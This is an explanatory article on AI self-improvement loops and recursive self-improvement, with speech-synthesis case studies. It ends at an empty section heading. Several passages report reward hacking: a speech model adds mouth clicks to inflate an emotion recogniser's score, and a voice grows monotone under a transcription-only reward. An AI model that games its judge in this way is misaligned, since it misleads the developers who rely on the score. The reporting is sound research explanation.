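# AI systems that judge and improve their own outputs, and whether the gains accelerate

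## What a self-improvement loop is and what would make it accelerate

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly produces outputs, a judge scores them, and the system keeps the better ones or learns from them. The outputs can be answers to maths problems, recordings of speech, or edits to the system's own code. The judge can be a person, a computer program, a second AI model, or the same model that produced the outputs. Engineers now build such loops routinely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on them from 2024 to 2026, of which 74% date from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

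If an AI system gets better at improving AI systems, each improvement could make the next one easier, and progress could speed up. Most loops in use today don't work this way, but people call them "self-improvement" too.

### The four steps

Every loop has four steps: generate, judge, select and write back. For example, a home baker who wants a better loaf makes four on Saturday, each with a different amount of water (generate). A neighbour tastes all four and gives each a mark (judge). The baker picks the loaf with the highest mark (select) and copies its quantities onto the recipe card (write back). The following Saturday, the baker starts from the new card.

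In an AI system, the generator produces the candidates, and the write-back is the lasting change that a round makes to the system. Engineers sometimes leave out the write-back on purpose. In best-of-N, for example, the system generates N candidates and returns the one that the judge scores highest, which gives the user a better answer but leaves the model unchanged.

A loop can only improve what its judge rewards. If the neighbour marks the loaves by height alone, more yeast will raise the marks but spoil the bread. AI researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the judge's score without improving what the designers wanted it to measure. The usual protection is a held-out test, an evaluation on material that the loop never used to choose its changes. For the bread, that would mean serving it to guests who took no part in the Saturday tastings.

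*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle more finely for language models, the AI systems that write text, into acquiring data, selecting it, training on it, refining outputs during use, and evaluating throughout. Under the paper's definition, a loop can rely on outside teachers, checkers or critics and still count as self-improvement, as long as people don't label or correct outputs along the way.

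Much of the write-back in AI happens through training, and a few terms cover most of it:

- A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.
- In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a judge scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.
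- Preference training uses pairs of outputs, with a label on the better one, and shifts the model towards outputs of that sort.
- Distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt what a slower procedure, such as best-of-N, produces.

Distillation can turn best-of-N into a complete loop. The model writes sixteen answers to each question, a judge picks one, and training on the picks makes the model's first attempt resemble the answers the judge used to pick from sixteen. The next round then starts with a better model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works similarly. The model writes text leading to an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes text like that in the successful attempts more common. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics.

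### Three things that people call self-improvement

People in AI use "self-improvement" for three different things: fixing a single output, changing the system so that its later outputs are better, and improving the method for finding such changes. A baker does the first by adding water to dry dough, the second by correcting the recipe card, and the third by buying an accurate scale and changing one ingredient at a time.

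The first is revising a single output. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, with its weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues regard the gains as real and measurable, but they do not last beyond the task.

The second is changing the system itself, which may mean changing the model's weights or its harness. The harness is the instructions, tools, memory and controlling code that turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks in steps. Changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely, and so can errors in it. Unlike a mistake in one answer, which does not outlast that answer, a faulty procedure in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it.

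The third is improving the process that makes the changes, for example with a stricter judge, a better way of inventing practice problems, or a more efficient training method. A system can easily have the second without the third. Chen and colleagues describe a problem in industrial practice called "scientific amnesia". Companies ran repeated rounds of preference training on a model, and the model kept the behaviour it had learned, but the pipeline accumulated no knowledge about how to run the next round better.

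### Bounded and recursive self-improvement

In bounded self-improvement, a system improves against a fixed judge, using a procedure that does not itself improve. For example, the baker with one neighbour and an unchanging Saturday routine makes bread that gets closer to what the neighbour likes best, then stops improving once it gets there. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one.

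Researchers define recursive self-improvement slightly differently. Chen and colleagues call self-improvement open-ended and recursive only when a system changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed outside standard constrains it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a separate survey with the same main title, instead require that gains strengthen the capacity to produce later gains. An agent that rewrites its own code to become a better programmer, while a fixed set of programming tests scores every version, would fail the first definition but could meet the second. Wu and colleagues' definition is easier to check because it only requires comparing one round with the next. Repeated optimisation alone does not meet it, since a loop can run many times without getting better at improving.

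The classic argument for taking recursive self-improvement seriously comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good explained how another round of improvement becomes possible, but not how much each machine would gain over the last. An explosion requires those gains to stay steady or grow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyses the limits that computation places on them.

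By 2026, companies were using the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, in announcements without agreeing on what it meant. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, reported that some leading AI companies apply the term whenever AI feeds into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that on a "more grounded" view, a kind of RSI has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

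Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes current "progress toward RSI" and says the company does not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. OpenAI already has an RSI team, which builds systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research, according to the job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*. In Fortune, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) uses an intermediate definition, in which AI designs and builds the next generation of models with little human intervention.

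The term has other uses. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applies it to models that keep learning after training ends, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Google was exploring. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which a system rebuilds itself in a more efficient form while keeping its memories and goals.

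Recursive self-improvement has existed for years under the broadest of these definitions. Under the narrowest, nobody had achieved it by August 2026, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still selected research goals and validated results.

The company definitions also cover who does the work, which is separate from whether the work gets easier. Chen and colleagues place human involvement on its own scale. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, where nearly all the work in their survey sits, an automatic signal drives the loop and people audit the outcomes. At the far end, no human reviews anything. Such a loop can still stall after three rounds. Progress can also speed up with people involved, and Anthropic expects gains to compound even if people keep choosing the research directions. Many people equate automation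 with acceleration for a reason that Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave the Associated Press: AI works much faster than humans, so the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

### How much a judge can be trusted

A loop improves only what its judge rewards, so the quality of the judge limits what the loop can achieve. Chen and colleagues rank judges in four levels, from most to least reliable.

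| Judge | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Covers the fewest tasks |
| Execution feedback | Software tests, compilers, benchmarks | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Knows no more than its training gave it, and generators learn to please it |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its own answers | Cheapest to obtain and easiest to game |

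A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A self-improvement loop that uses one can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Tests are weaker because they check only some cases. Both are external checks, meaning that their results do not depend on how the generator rates its own output.

Learned judges can assess a much wider range of outputs, including essays, conversation and speech. Language models that grade answers agree with human raters about 80% of the time, according to work that Chen and colleagues cite, but they also favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own answers. Researchers have also found that if training optimizes any learned score hard enough, true quality peaks and then falls while the score keeps rising. The lowest-ranked judges share their weights with the generator, so they tend to share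 its mistakes, and a model that is confidently wrong will give its own error a high mark.

In the Mirror Loop study, one experiment in the survey, models from three providers worked at that lowest level, criticising and rewriting their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The change from one version to the next fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording. A single outside verification step in round three got them making progress again.

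Chen and colleagues observe that the strength of self-improvement follows this ranking across the papers they read. They call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Their caution is justified because nobody has put all these loops on a common scale, and the tasks with the best judges, mathematics and programming, also differ from the rest in other ways that may make them easier to improve on. Even a reliable judge does not guarantee success. In one study that the survey covers, Lin trained code-writing models on a checkable pass-or-fail reward, and the models' success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

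The ranking also leaves out the choice of goal. A proof checker can verify a proof even if nobody needed the theorem. Choosing which questions are worth answering comes before all four levels, and people still do most of it.

### Testing whether gains compound

Gains compound when one round's gains make the next round's larger or quicker. The simplest test is to compare how much each round adds. The table shows three imaginary loops that each gain 10 points in the first round. After that, each gain is half the previous one in the first loop, equal to it in the second, and 20% larger in the third.

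| Round | Shrinking: gain (total) | Steady: gain (total) | Growing: gain (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |
| 2 | 5 (15) | 10 (20) | 12 (22) |
| 3 | 2.5 (17.5) | 10 (30) | 14.4 (36.4) |
| 4 | 1.25 (18.75) | 10 (40) | 17.3 (53.7) |
| 10 | 0.02 (just under 20) | 10 (100) | 51.6 (about 260) |

All three systems improve in every round, but only the last one accelerates. They differ in *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before. When *r* is below 1, the total gain can never exceed the first gain divided by 1 − *r*. For the shrinking loop, that limit is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20 points. When *r* equals 1, the total climbs in a straight line, and when *r* is above 1, it curves upwards.

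Real measurements are harder to interpret. A loop with *r* at 0.9 gains 10, then 9, then 8.1, which looks almost steady over three rounds, but its total gain can never exceed 100. The rounds must also use the same amount of computing power to be comparable. If the third round used twice as much as the second, a larger gain may reflect only the extra computing power. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own count of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August 2026 while the company's supply of computing power was also growing. The length of each round matters too, because a loop that gains 10 points every round is still accelerating if its rounds take ten weeks, then eight, then six.

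Gains can shrink from round to round even as a system gets better at improving itself, because the easy improvements usually come first. Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round and 8 in its second, and that the original version, given the same budget and starting point for the second round, would have gained only 5. The first round made the system better at improving itself, so the loop is recursive, but the problems got harder faster than the system got better at solving them. For gains to accelerate, the system has to improve faster than the problems get harder. Wu and colleagues find that systems in limited settings have improved how they produce later updates, but that as of September 2026 existing studies had not established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

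Three questions therefore apply to any loop, from a speech model to an AI laboratory. Who judges the output, and does that judgment depend on the generator's own opinion? What does each round change, and where does the change persist: in the weights, the instructions, the code, or nowhere? Does the next round of improvement get easier, given the same resources and measured on a held-out test?

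## A speech model that transcribes its own recordings and learns from the good ones

Text-to-speech software turns text into spoken audio, and speech recognition software turns spoken audio into text. Together they can test a speech model automatically. The model reads a sentence aloud, a recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program compares the transcript with the original sentence. Several research groups have built self-improvement loops that use this test.

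The comparison usually produces a word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with the intended text and counts the substituted words (S), the missing words (D, for deletions) and the extra words (I, for insertions):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ number of words in the intended text

Suppose the intended sentence is "The ship left the harbour at dawn" and the transcript reads "The sheep left harbour at dawn". Of the seven intended words, one is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. A recording that repeats "at dawn" a dozen times can score above 1, because extra words also count as errors.

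### The machine speech chain of 2017

*Listening while Speaking* (Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura, 2017) described an early version of the loop, called a machine speech chain after the way people monitor their own voices as they talk. It joined a speaking model to a listening model so that each could help train the other.

In the first experiment, both models learned from 10,000 recordings with matching text. The researchers then added 40,000 sentences without recordings and 40,000 recordings without text. Given only a sentence, the speaking model read it aloud and the listening model transcribed the audio. Training adjusted the listening model to bring its transcript closer to the original sentence. Given only a recording, the listening model transcribed it and the speaking model read the transcript aloud. Training adjusted the speaking model to bring its audio closer to the original recording.

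On a test with one synthetic voice, the listening model had a character error rate of 5.44%, compared with 10.06% for a model that had learned only from the matched pairs. With about 50 human speakers, the rate was 19.99%, compared with 26.47%. The speaking model also improved.

The original sentence or recording served as the correct answer, so neither model had to judge its own output. But the chain had no step for selecting good outputs, so the models also trained on the bad ones.

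### Generate, transcribe, compare, keep, train

Many newer speech models work like language models. *LLaSA* (2025) describes one such family, Llasa, which adapts the language model Llama to speech. A codec, a program that compresses audio, converts each second of sound into 50 tokens and can turn tokens back into sound. The model takes text as input and predicts the speech tokens one at a time. The predictions are partly random, so the same sentence gives a different recording every time.

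Most recordings come out well, but a few fail badly. The audio is silent, stops early, loops on one syllable or contains an unrelated phrase. In June 2026, three researchers at Transformer Lab tried to remove these failures with a self-improvement loop. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation*, describe five steps:

1. The speech model records the same sentence several times.
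2. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes each recording.
3. A program works out each transcript's word error rate against the intended sentence.
4. The program throws out recordings that are silent or cut short, and keeps the one with the lowest word error rate.
5. Fine-tuning on the kept recordings, one for each training sentence, makes the model's first attempt more like them.

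The first four steps are best-of-N. The fifth is distillation, which writes the gain back into the model's weights.

Asaria and colleagues counted a recording as a catastrophic failure if it had fewer than 25 speech tokens (half a second of sound), if its transcript had at most one word, or if its word error rate was above 0.5. This standard is lenient, since a recording with four wrong words out of ten would pass. They chose it partly because Whisper may write "25" where the text has "twenty-five", and these mismatches had outweighed the real errors in sentences with numbers and dates.

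The smallest Llasa model, Llasa-1B, was tested on two sets of sentences it had not trained on. The hard set had 26 handwritten prompts, including long sentences and tongue-twisters. The standard set had 120 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobooks. Separate tests covered rare words and numbers.

### What extra attempts achieve

Best-of-N fails on a prompt only if all N recordings fail. On LibriSpeech, the failure rate was 0.058 with one attempt and zero with two. The hard set needed more attempts to reach zero, and its published rates correspond to failures on 7, 4, 1 and 0 of the 26 prompts as N increased. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt at every prompt had the same independent 0.269 chance of failing.

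| Attempts | Prompts still failing | Observed rate | Rate if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 26 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 4 of 26 | 0.154 | 0.269² = 0.072 |
| 3 | 1 of 26 | 0.038 | 0.269³ = 0.019 |
| 4 | 0 of 26 | 0 | 0.269⁴ = 0.005 |

At two and three attempts, the observed failure rate is about twice what it would be if failures were independent, probably because some prompts are harder than others. If the model fails on a tongue-twister, it will probably fail on it again, whereas a failure on a plain sentence was probably bad luck. Of the seven prompts that failed on the first attempt, four (57%) also failed on the second, compared with the 27% expected if failures were independent.

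To get the true rate for N attempts, one has to raise each prompt's own failure chance to the power N and then take the average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula. If pᵢ is the chance of success on item i in a single attempt, then

failure rate after k attempts = average over all items of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose attempts never fail on half the prompts and fail 54% of the time on the other half. The average failure rate for one attempt is 27%, almost the same as on the hard set. All three attempts fail on 15.7% (0.54³) of the prompts in the second half, which is 7.9% of all prompts. Cubing the average failure rate would give only 2.0%, about a quarter of that.

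With only 26 prompts, the gap at three attempts proves little. If failures were independent, the expected rate of 0.019 would mean about half a prompt failing all three times, and the study observed one. Independent failures would still produce at least one such prompt in about 40% of experiments this size.

The zero failure rate at four attempts is also less certain than it looks. When a test finds no failures, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible rate as 3 divided by the number of trials. Asaria and colleagues divided by all 156 recordings, six for each prompt, and got 0.019. But best-of-N gives one pass or fail per prompt, so there were only 26 trials, and the estimate should be 0.115.

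Larger experiments with language models show the effect of uneven difficulty more clearly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each extra attempt. The average over all the problems falls much more slowly, because the hardest ones come to account for most of the remaining failures. Extra attempts therefore help a lot at first and then less and less. A prompt that fails 99% of the time still has a 97% chance of failing three times in a row.

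### Putting the gain into the model

Best-of-N multiplies the compute needed for every recording, so Asaria and colleagues used distillation to get some of the benefit in a single attempt. In a separate, larger sample from the hard set, 31 of the original model's 156 recordings failed (19.9%). After one pass of fine-tuning on the kept recordings, 15 of 156 failed (9.6%), a 52% reduction. In a second version, preference training also showed the model a rejected recording for each sentence, and 13 of 156 failed (8.3%), a 58% reduction from the original.

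The two versions' results are too close to show which is better, and in another comparison three kinds of preference training did no better than plain fine-tuning. Most of the useful information seems to have come from the winning recordings. Distillation recovered only part of the gain from best-of-N, since the best of three attempts from the original model failed less often (0.038) than one attempt from either distilled model.

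On LibriSpeech, Llasa-1B's failure rate was 0.058 both before and after distillation. Asaria and colleagues suggest that distillation helps most where the model can produce a good recording but often doesn't. They note that their two test sets also differ in source, length and vocabulary, so difficulty may not fully explain the results.

They ran the same LibriSpeech test on three other models:

| Model | One attempt | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | One attempt after distillation |
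|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Orpheus-3B | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |
| CSM-1B | 0.017 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Llasa-3B | 0.108 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.142 |

Llasa-3B, a larger version of the main model, was the exception. It failed more often than the smaller one, still failed when given three attempts, and got slightly worse after distillation. The researchers had capped its recordings at 1,024 tokens, about 20 seconds of speech, to stop a suspected hang. The cap may have cut off longer sentences and turned good recordings into failures, so the result doesn't show that larger models don't benefit from the method.

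### Repeated rounds

To test whether repeating the distillation helps, Asaria and colleagues ran three rounds, each time making new recordings with the latest model, scoring them and training again. This version had the lowest failure rates in the study, with 1 of 78 recordings failing after preference training and 2 of 78 after plain fine-tuning.

These results are inconclusive. For 1 failure in 78, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.069, which overlaps the interval for a single pass. The researchers chose this figure afterwards as the lowest of many conditions, and the lowest of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. They call repeated rounds a promising direction but do not claim an improvement. They did not publish the failure rate for each round, so the study does not show whether the gains grew or shrank.

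### Why the intended text makes a good answer key

A text-to-speech system always has the text it is supposed to read. The judge therefore only has to transcribe the recording, without deciding what a good one would contain, and a program counts the words that differ from the text.

Whisper is itself a trained model, but its job here is narrow, and it serves as an external check on the speech model. A silent recording contains no words for it to match to the intended text. Essays have no such reference text, so a model that grades them has to rely on its own standard of quality.

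The same advantage explains why repeated attempts work well in programming. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software faults. The share it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They found that such gains directly improve performance where a program can verify the answers, as in coding and formal proofs. Elsewhere, there may be no reliable way to pick out a correct answer from the 250 attempts.

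Asaria and colleagues call their judge an oracle because it uses the intended text, and they treat the best-of-N rates as an upper limit on what the method can do. That seems too cautious, since anyone who asks for a recording supplies the text. A better reason for caution is that the researchers used the same kind of test to choose the recordings and to measure the result.

Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, measured how much this can matter. They made three recordings of each sentence with a different speech model, F5-TTS, and used various recognisers to choose the best. They then scored the chosen recordings with other recognisers and compared each score with the best that the same recogniser gave any of the three.

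Selection achieved 26% of the possible improvement when a recogniser from the Whisper family both chose the recordings and scored them, but only 8% when wav2vec 2.0, from another family, chose and Whisper scored. When wav2vec 2.0 did both, the figure was again 26%. Each family favoured recordings that suited its own recognisers. Combining the two families' rankings gave more dependable gains, and with five recordings per sentence, the error rate fell under all three scoring recognisers.

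This bias probably matters less for catastrophic failures such as silence and endless loops, which any recogniser should catch, than for the small errors that remain once those failures are gone.

The judge also checks only the words. A flat, robotic reading can get a perfect score, because a transcript doesn't record how natural the speech sounds. In *LLaSA*, the developers searched for recordings that best matched a target voice, and the error rate on a hard Chinese test fell only from 12.1% to 11.3%. When they added a final selection step based on Whisper transcripts, it fell to 5.2%.

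### The rare-word limit

Rare words were the clearest limit on the self-verification loop. Asaria and colleagues tested ten prompts with words such as "otorhinolaryngologist" (an ear, nose and throat doctor). Only two of the ten produced a faithful recording in three attempts. When every attempt fails, best-of-N has no good recording to select and distillation has none to train on. The researchers call this "a genuine limit rather than a sampling problem".

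They had not checked how often Whisper misses rare words that people pronounce correctly. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured this in October, in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*. They played human recordings of LibriSpeech sentences to three recognisers, one of them a version of Whisper. Each missed between 30% and 33% of the very rare words, those that occur less than about once in three million words. The one they studied in detail missed only 1.5% of common words.

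They then tested two speech models, F5-TTS and Kokoro, and counted an error only if none of the three recognisers identified the word in any of several recordings. For very rare words that at least one recogniser had identified in the human version, the apparent error rate fell from 10–13% to 3–5%, which means the recognisers had caused much of the apparent failure.

Rare words were still the hardest, and common ones had almost no errors. About half of the remaining errors may be false alarms, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", but the team had not yet run a listening test. They did not retest Llasa, so its rare-word limit may be partly real and partly due to Whisper. Either way, the loop can't fix the limit alone. If the judge rejects a correct pronunciation, the model never trains on it.

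### Twister: improving the listener

In *A Self-Refining Framework for Enhancing ASR Using TTS-Synthesized Data*, Chou, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used the loop to improve the recogniser instead. They wanted a version of Whisper that worked better on Taiwanese Mandarin, including speech that switches between Mandarin and English, and named the result Twister.

In this design, the existing recogniser transcribes 6,000 hours of unlabelled speech. A speech model trains on those transcripts and then reads a large amount of ordinary written text aloud. The recogniser then trains on the resulting pairs of text and audio.

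Many Mandarin words sound alike but have different characters, so a recogniser trained directly on its own transcripts would learn to repeat its wrong choices of character. Synthetic speech avoids this problem because it is generated from text that is already correct. The speech model can still misread the text, so a smaller version of Whisper transcribed the audio, and a program compared the sounds in the transcript with those in the text. This filter cut 10,000 hours of synthetic speech to 4,000.

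| Test | Whisper, error rate | Twister, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short Taiwanese Mandarin clips | 9.84% | 7.97% |
| Mixed Mandarin and English, synthetic voices | 29.49% | 13.01% |
| University lectures on machine learning | 6.13% | 4.98% |
| General long recordings | 11.45% | 11.37% |
| Online courses | 9.50% | 9.94% |

The largest gain, a 56% reduction, came on a test that uses synthetic voices, which may suit a model trained on synthetic speech. Some of the other gains came from better language detection. On one set of Mandarin conversations, Twister's error rate was 16.04%, against 17.49% for the original model, but the original's rate fell to 13.75% when the researchers specified Mandarin as the language.

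The experiment was also less of a closed loop than the design. Chou and colleagues used a ready-made speech model, BreezyVoice, and added some real recordings from existing speech recognition datasets. They ran the loop once, and only the recogniser improved. The next step would be to have Twister transcribe the speech again and train a better speech model on the result, but they left repeated rounds to future work.

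### Reverse inference: the model's own behaviour as a test

In an earlier design, the speech model itself did part of the judging. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Reverse Inference Optimization*, worked with VoiceCraft, a model that copies a voice from a three-second sample. Such models train on human recordings, but in use they continue from their own output, so small errors can build up.

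The method tests whether a recording is good enough for the model to continue from. VoiceCraft is given a human voice sample and generates a new sentence in that voice. It then uses its own recording as the voice sample and generates the words of the original human one. If the second result is also good, the first recording passes. The researchers had noticed that some recordings seemed fine on their own but gave poor results when the model continued from them.

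The scores still came from outside the speech model. A separate model estimated how listeners would rate both recordings, and the researchers ranked the first recordings by the average of the two ratings. They then filtered the best and worst by word error rate. They chose 200 good and 200 bad examples from 2,000 recordings, and training on them took ten minutes on one chip.

The share of recordings with a word error rate above 20% fell from 51% to 4%, and the share with a poor estimated rating fell from 27% to 1%. Most of the improvement came without the reverse test. A version that left it out cut the first share to 11% and the second to 4%.

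The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that deals with the same build-up of errors without a judge. The developers let the model take one step from its own prediction and then train it to steer back towards the original recording. Since that recording is the target, there are no candidates to rank. The finished system has a word error rate of 1.30% on a standard English test and 6.60% on a hard Chinese one.

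Hu and colleagues suggested two ways to repeat their loop but tested neither. The improved model could produce better examples for another round of training, or a recording could go through several forward and reverse passes before selection.

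## Judging how natural speech sounds, and in what sense the speech loop is self-improvement

Word error rate depends only on which words a recogniser identifies. "You're leaving on Friday" gets the same score whether the speaker says it as a statement, as a question or while sobbing. The score doesn't measure prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech.

Unlike the words, prosody has no single correct version, because two actors can read the same line differently and both read it well. Developers often add a second automatic score, speaker similarity, which compares a numerical summary of the voice with a summary of a reference recording. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* that this score captures who is speaking but largely not how they deliver the line. A model can do well on both scores and still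 sound synthetic.

*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well transcription errors predict which recording listeners prefer. From each pair of recordings of the same Chinese sentence, the researchers picked the one with fewer errors. This matched the human choice in 18.75% of 400 pairs with fairly obvious differences, and in 6.76% of 207 pairs with subtle ones. Random guessing would match about half the time. Ties probably explain the low figures, although the researchers don't state how they counted them. In the subtle pairs, the recogniser got only 1.27% of characters wrong, so both recordings often had perfect transcripts and couldn't be ranked by error rate.

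### A better transcript and a worse voice

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, 2025) showed what can happen when a loop trains on transcripts anyway. They first trained Llasa-1B, the same speech model as in the transcription loop, on 36,000 hours of Korean speech. They then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's speech from real customer calls to give it a natural conversational style.

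Next came reinforcement learning on 1.6 million sentences. The reward combined two signals tied to transcription, the character error rate and a likelihood score. The researchers converted each to a number between 0 and 1, here called A (accuracy) and L (likelihood), and took a weighted harmonic mean:

reward = 1 ÷ (0.6/A + 0.4/L)

A bad result on either signal lowers the reward more under this formula than under an ordinary weighted average. If A is 0.9 and L is 0.3, the reward is 0.5 rather than 0.66. The formula includes no measure of pitch or rhythm, so the model lost no reward by speaking in a monotone.

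To measure naturalness, 27 people listened to pairs of recordings without knowing which system had made them and chose the one with the more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players based on their game results.

| Version | Character error rate | Listener rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
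| Transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcription reward plus speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The model trained with the transcription reward was the most accurate, but listeners liked it least. It rated 396 Elo points below the starting model, which under the usual formula means that listeners would prefer the starting model about 91% of the time. Pitch measurements confirmed that the voice had become flatter.

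Adding speaker similarity to the reward made training unstable. The model often failed to stop after reading the text, which raised the error rate above 40%. Listeners still rated its speech higher than the accurate but monotone speech.

### Replacing the automatic judge with people

Shin and colleagues then returned to the starting model and used people as judges. In each of three rounds, the latest model made new recordings, people chose the better one in each of 200 pairs, and preference training shifted the model towards their choices.

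All three versions sounded far better than the monotone one, but only the second beat the starting model. The paper describes the rating as rising in round 1, but it rose only relative to the monotone version. The 40-point lead in round 2 is also small, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each system took part in only about 130 comparisons. In a sample that size, chance alone could shift a win rate by 8 or 9 percentage points.

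The gains therefore show no sign of compounding from round to round. Shin and colleagues suggest that the model learned more from the early pairs because they differed more, while later pairs were too alike to carry much information. The method also needs new human labels every round, which Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement rules out.

Other teams have trained on transcripts without this kind of damage. Cai and colleagues rewarded low word error and high speaker similarity, and listeners rated the result about the same as before. Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025) found in *Multi-Reward GRPO* that a similar reward slightly raised Llasa's listener scores, from 3.68 to 3.77 out of 5 in Chinese and from 3.57 to 3.69 in English. Shin's team started with a model that already had a natural conversational style, so there may have been more naturalness to lose. The languages and reward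 formulas also differed, so we can't tell the cause from these studies.

Zhong and colleagues got larger gains by defining acceptable answers for one part of prosody, the pauses. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several plausible pause patterns for each sentence. During training, Whisper timed the words in each recording, and the speech model earned a reward if its pauses matched any of the accepted patterns. Scores had already reached 4.01 in Chinese and 3.90 in English with added rewards for sensible length and steadier output. The pause reward raised them to 4.25 and 4.12. Only ten people rated the recordings, and pauses are easier to write down than tone of voice, but the result suggests that part of naturalness can be checked against something like a reference text.

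### Mouth clicks that sounded like emotion to the judge

Scoring emotion requires a different judge. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) works with an existing method in which a trained emotion recogniser scores the speech. The method calculates how each small change in the output would alter the score, then adjusts the speech model to raise it. This makes training efficient, but it also quickly leads the speech model to exploit any flaw in the recogniser.

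In a case of reward hacking, the speech model learned to add unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". The recogniser scored these recordings high for emotion, but they sounded worse to people.

To fix this, the team retrained the recogniser on 10,000 Mandarin recordings that people had labelled as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. They softened the labels to discourage overconfidence, so an angry recording counted as 92% angry and 2% each of the other emotions. They also mixed pieces of different recordings and adjusted the labels to match, so that a tiny change in sound would be less likely to change the predicted emotion. Finally, they searched for the small distortions that most increased the recogniser's errors and trained it to classify the distorted recordings correctly.

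Twenty native speakers then rated 50 sentences from each version on a five-point scale:

| Version | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Trained against the ordinary recogniser | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Trained against the retrained recogniser | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

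The retrained recogniser led to the best scores on both measures. It is less certain that the ordinary recogniser did harm, because the naturalness score with it was lower than those of the original and fine-tuned models by less than the margin of error. The clicks are more direct evidence of reward hacking, but Wang and colleagues did not report how often they occurred.

A more robust judge can still be inaccurate. Retraining raised the recogniser's accuracy at identifying emotions from 64.4% to 81.7% on one Mandarin test, but only from 50.9% to 54.8% on another Chinese test. *HPRO* (2026), a later system for emotional speech, also changes the judge, by scoring the words and the style separately so that improving one does less harm to the other.

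### Teaching a model to listen

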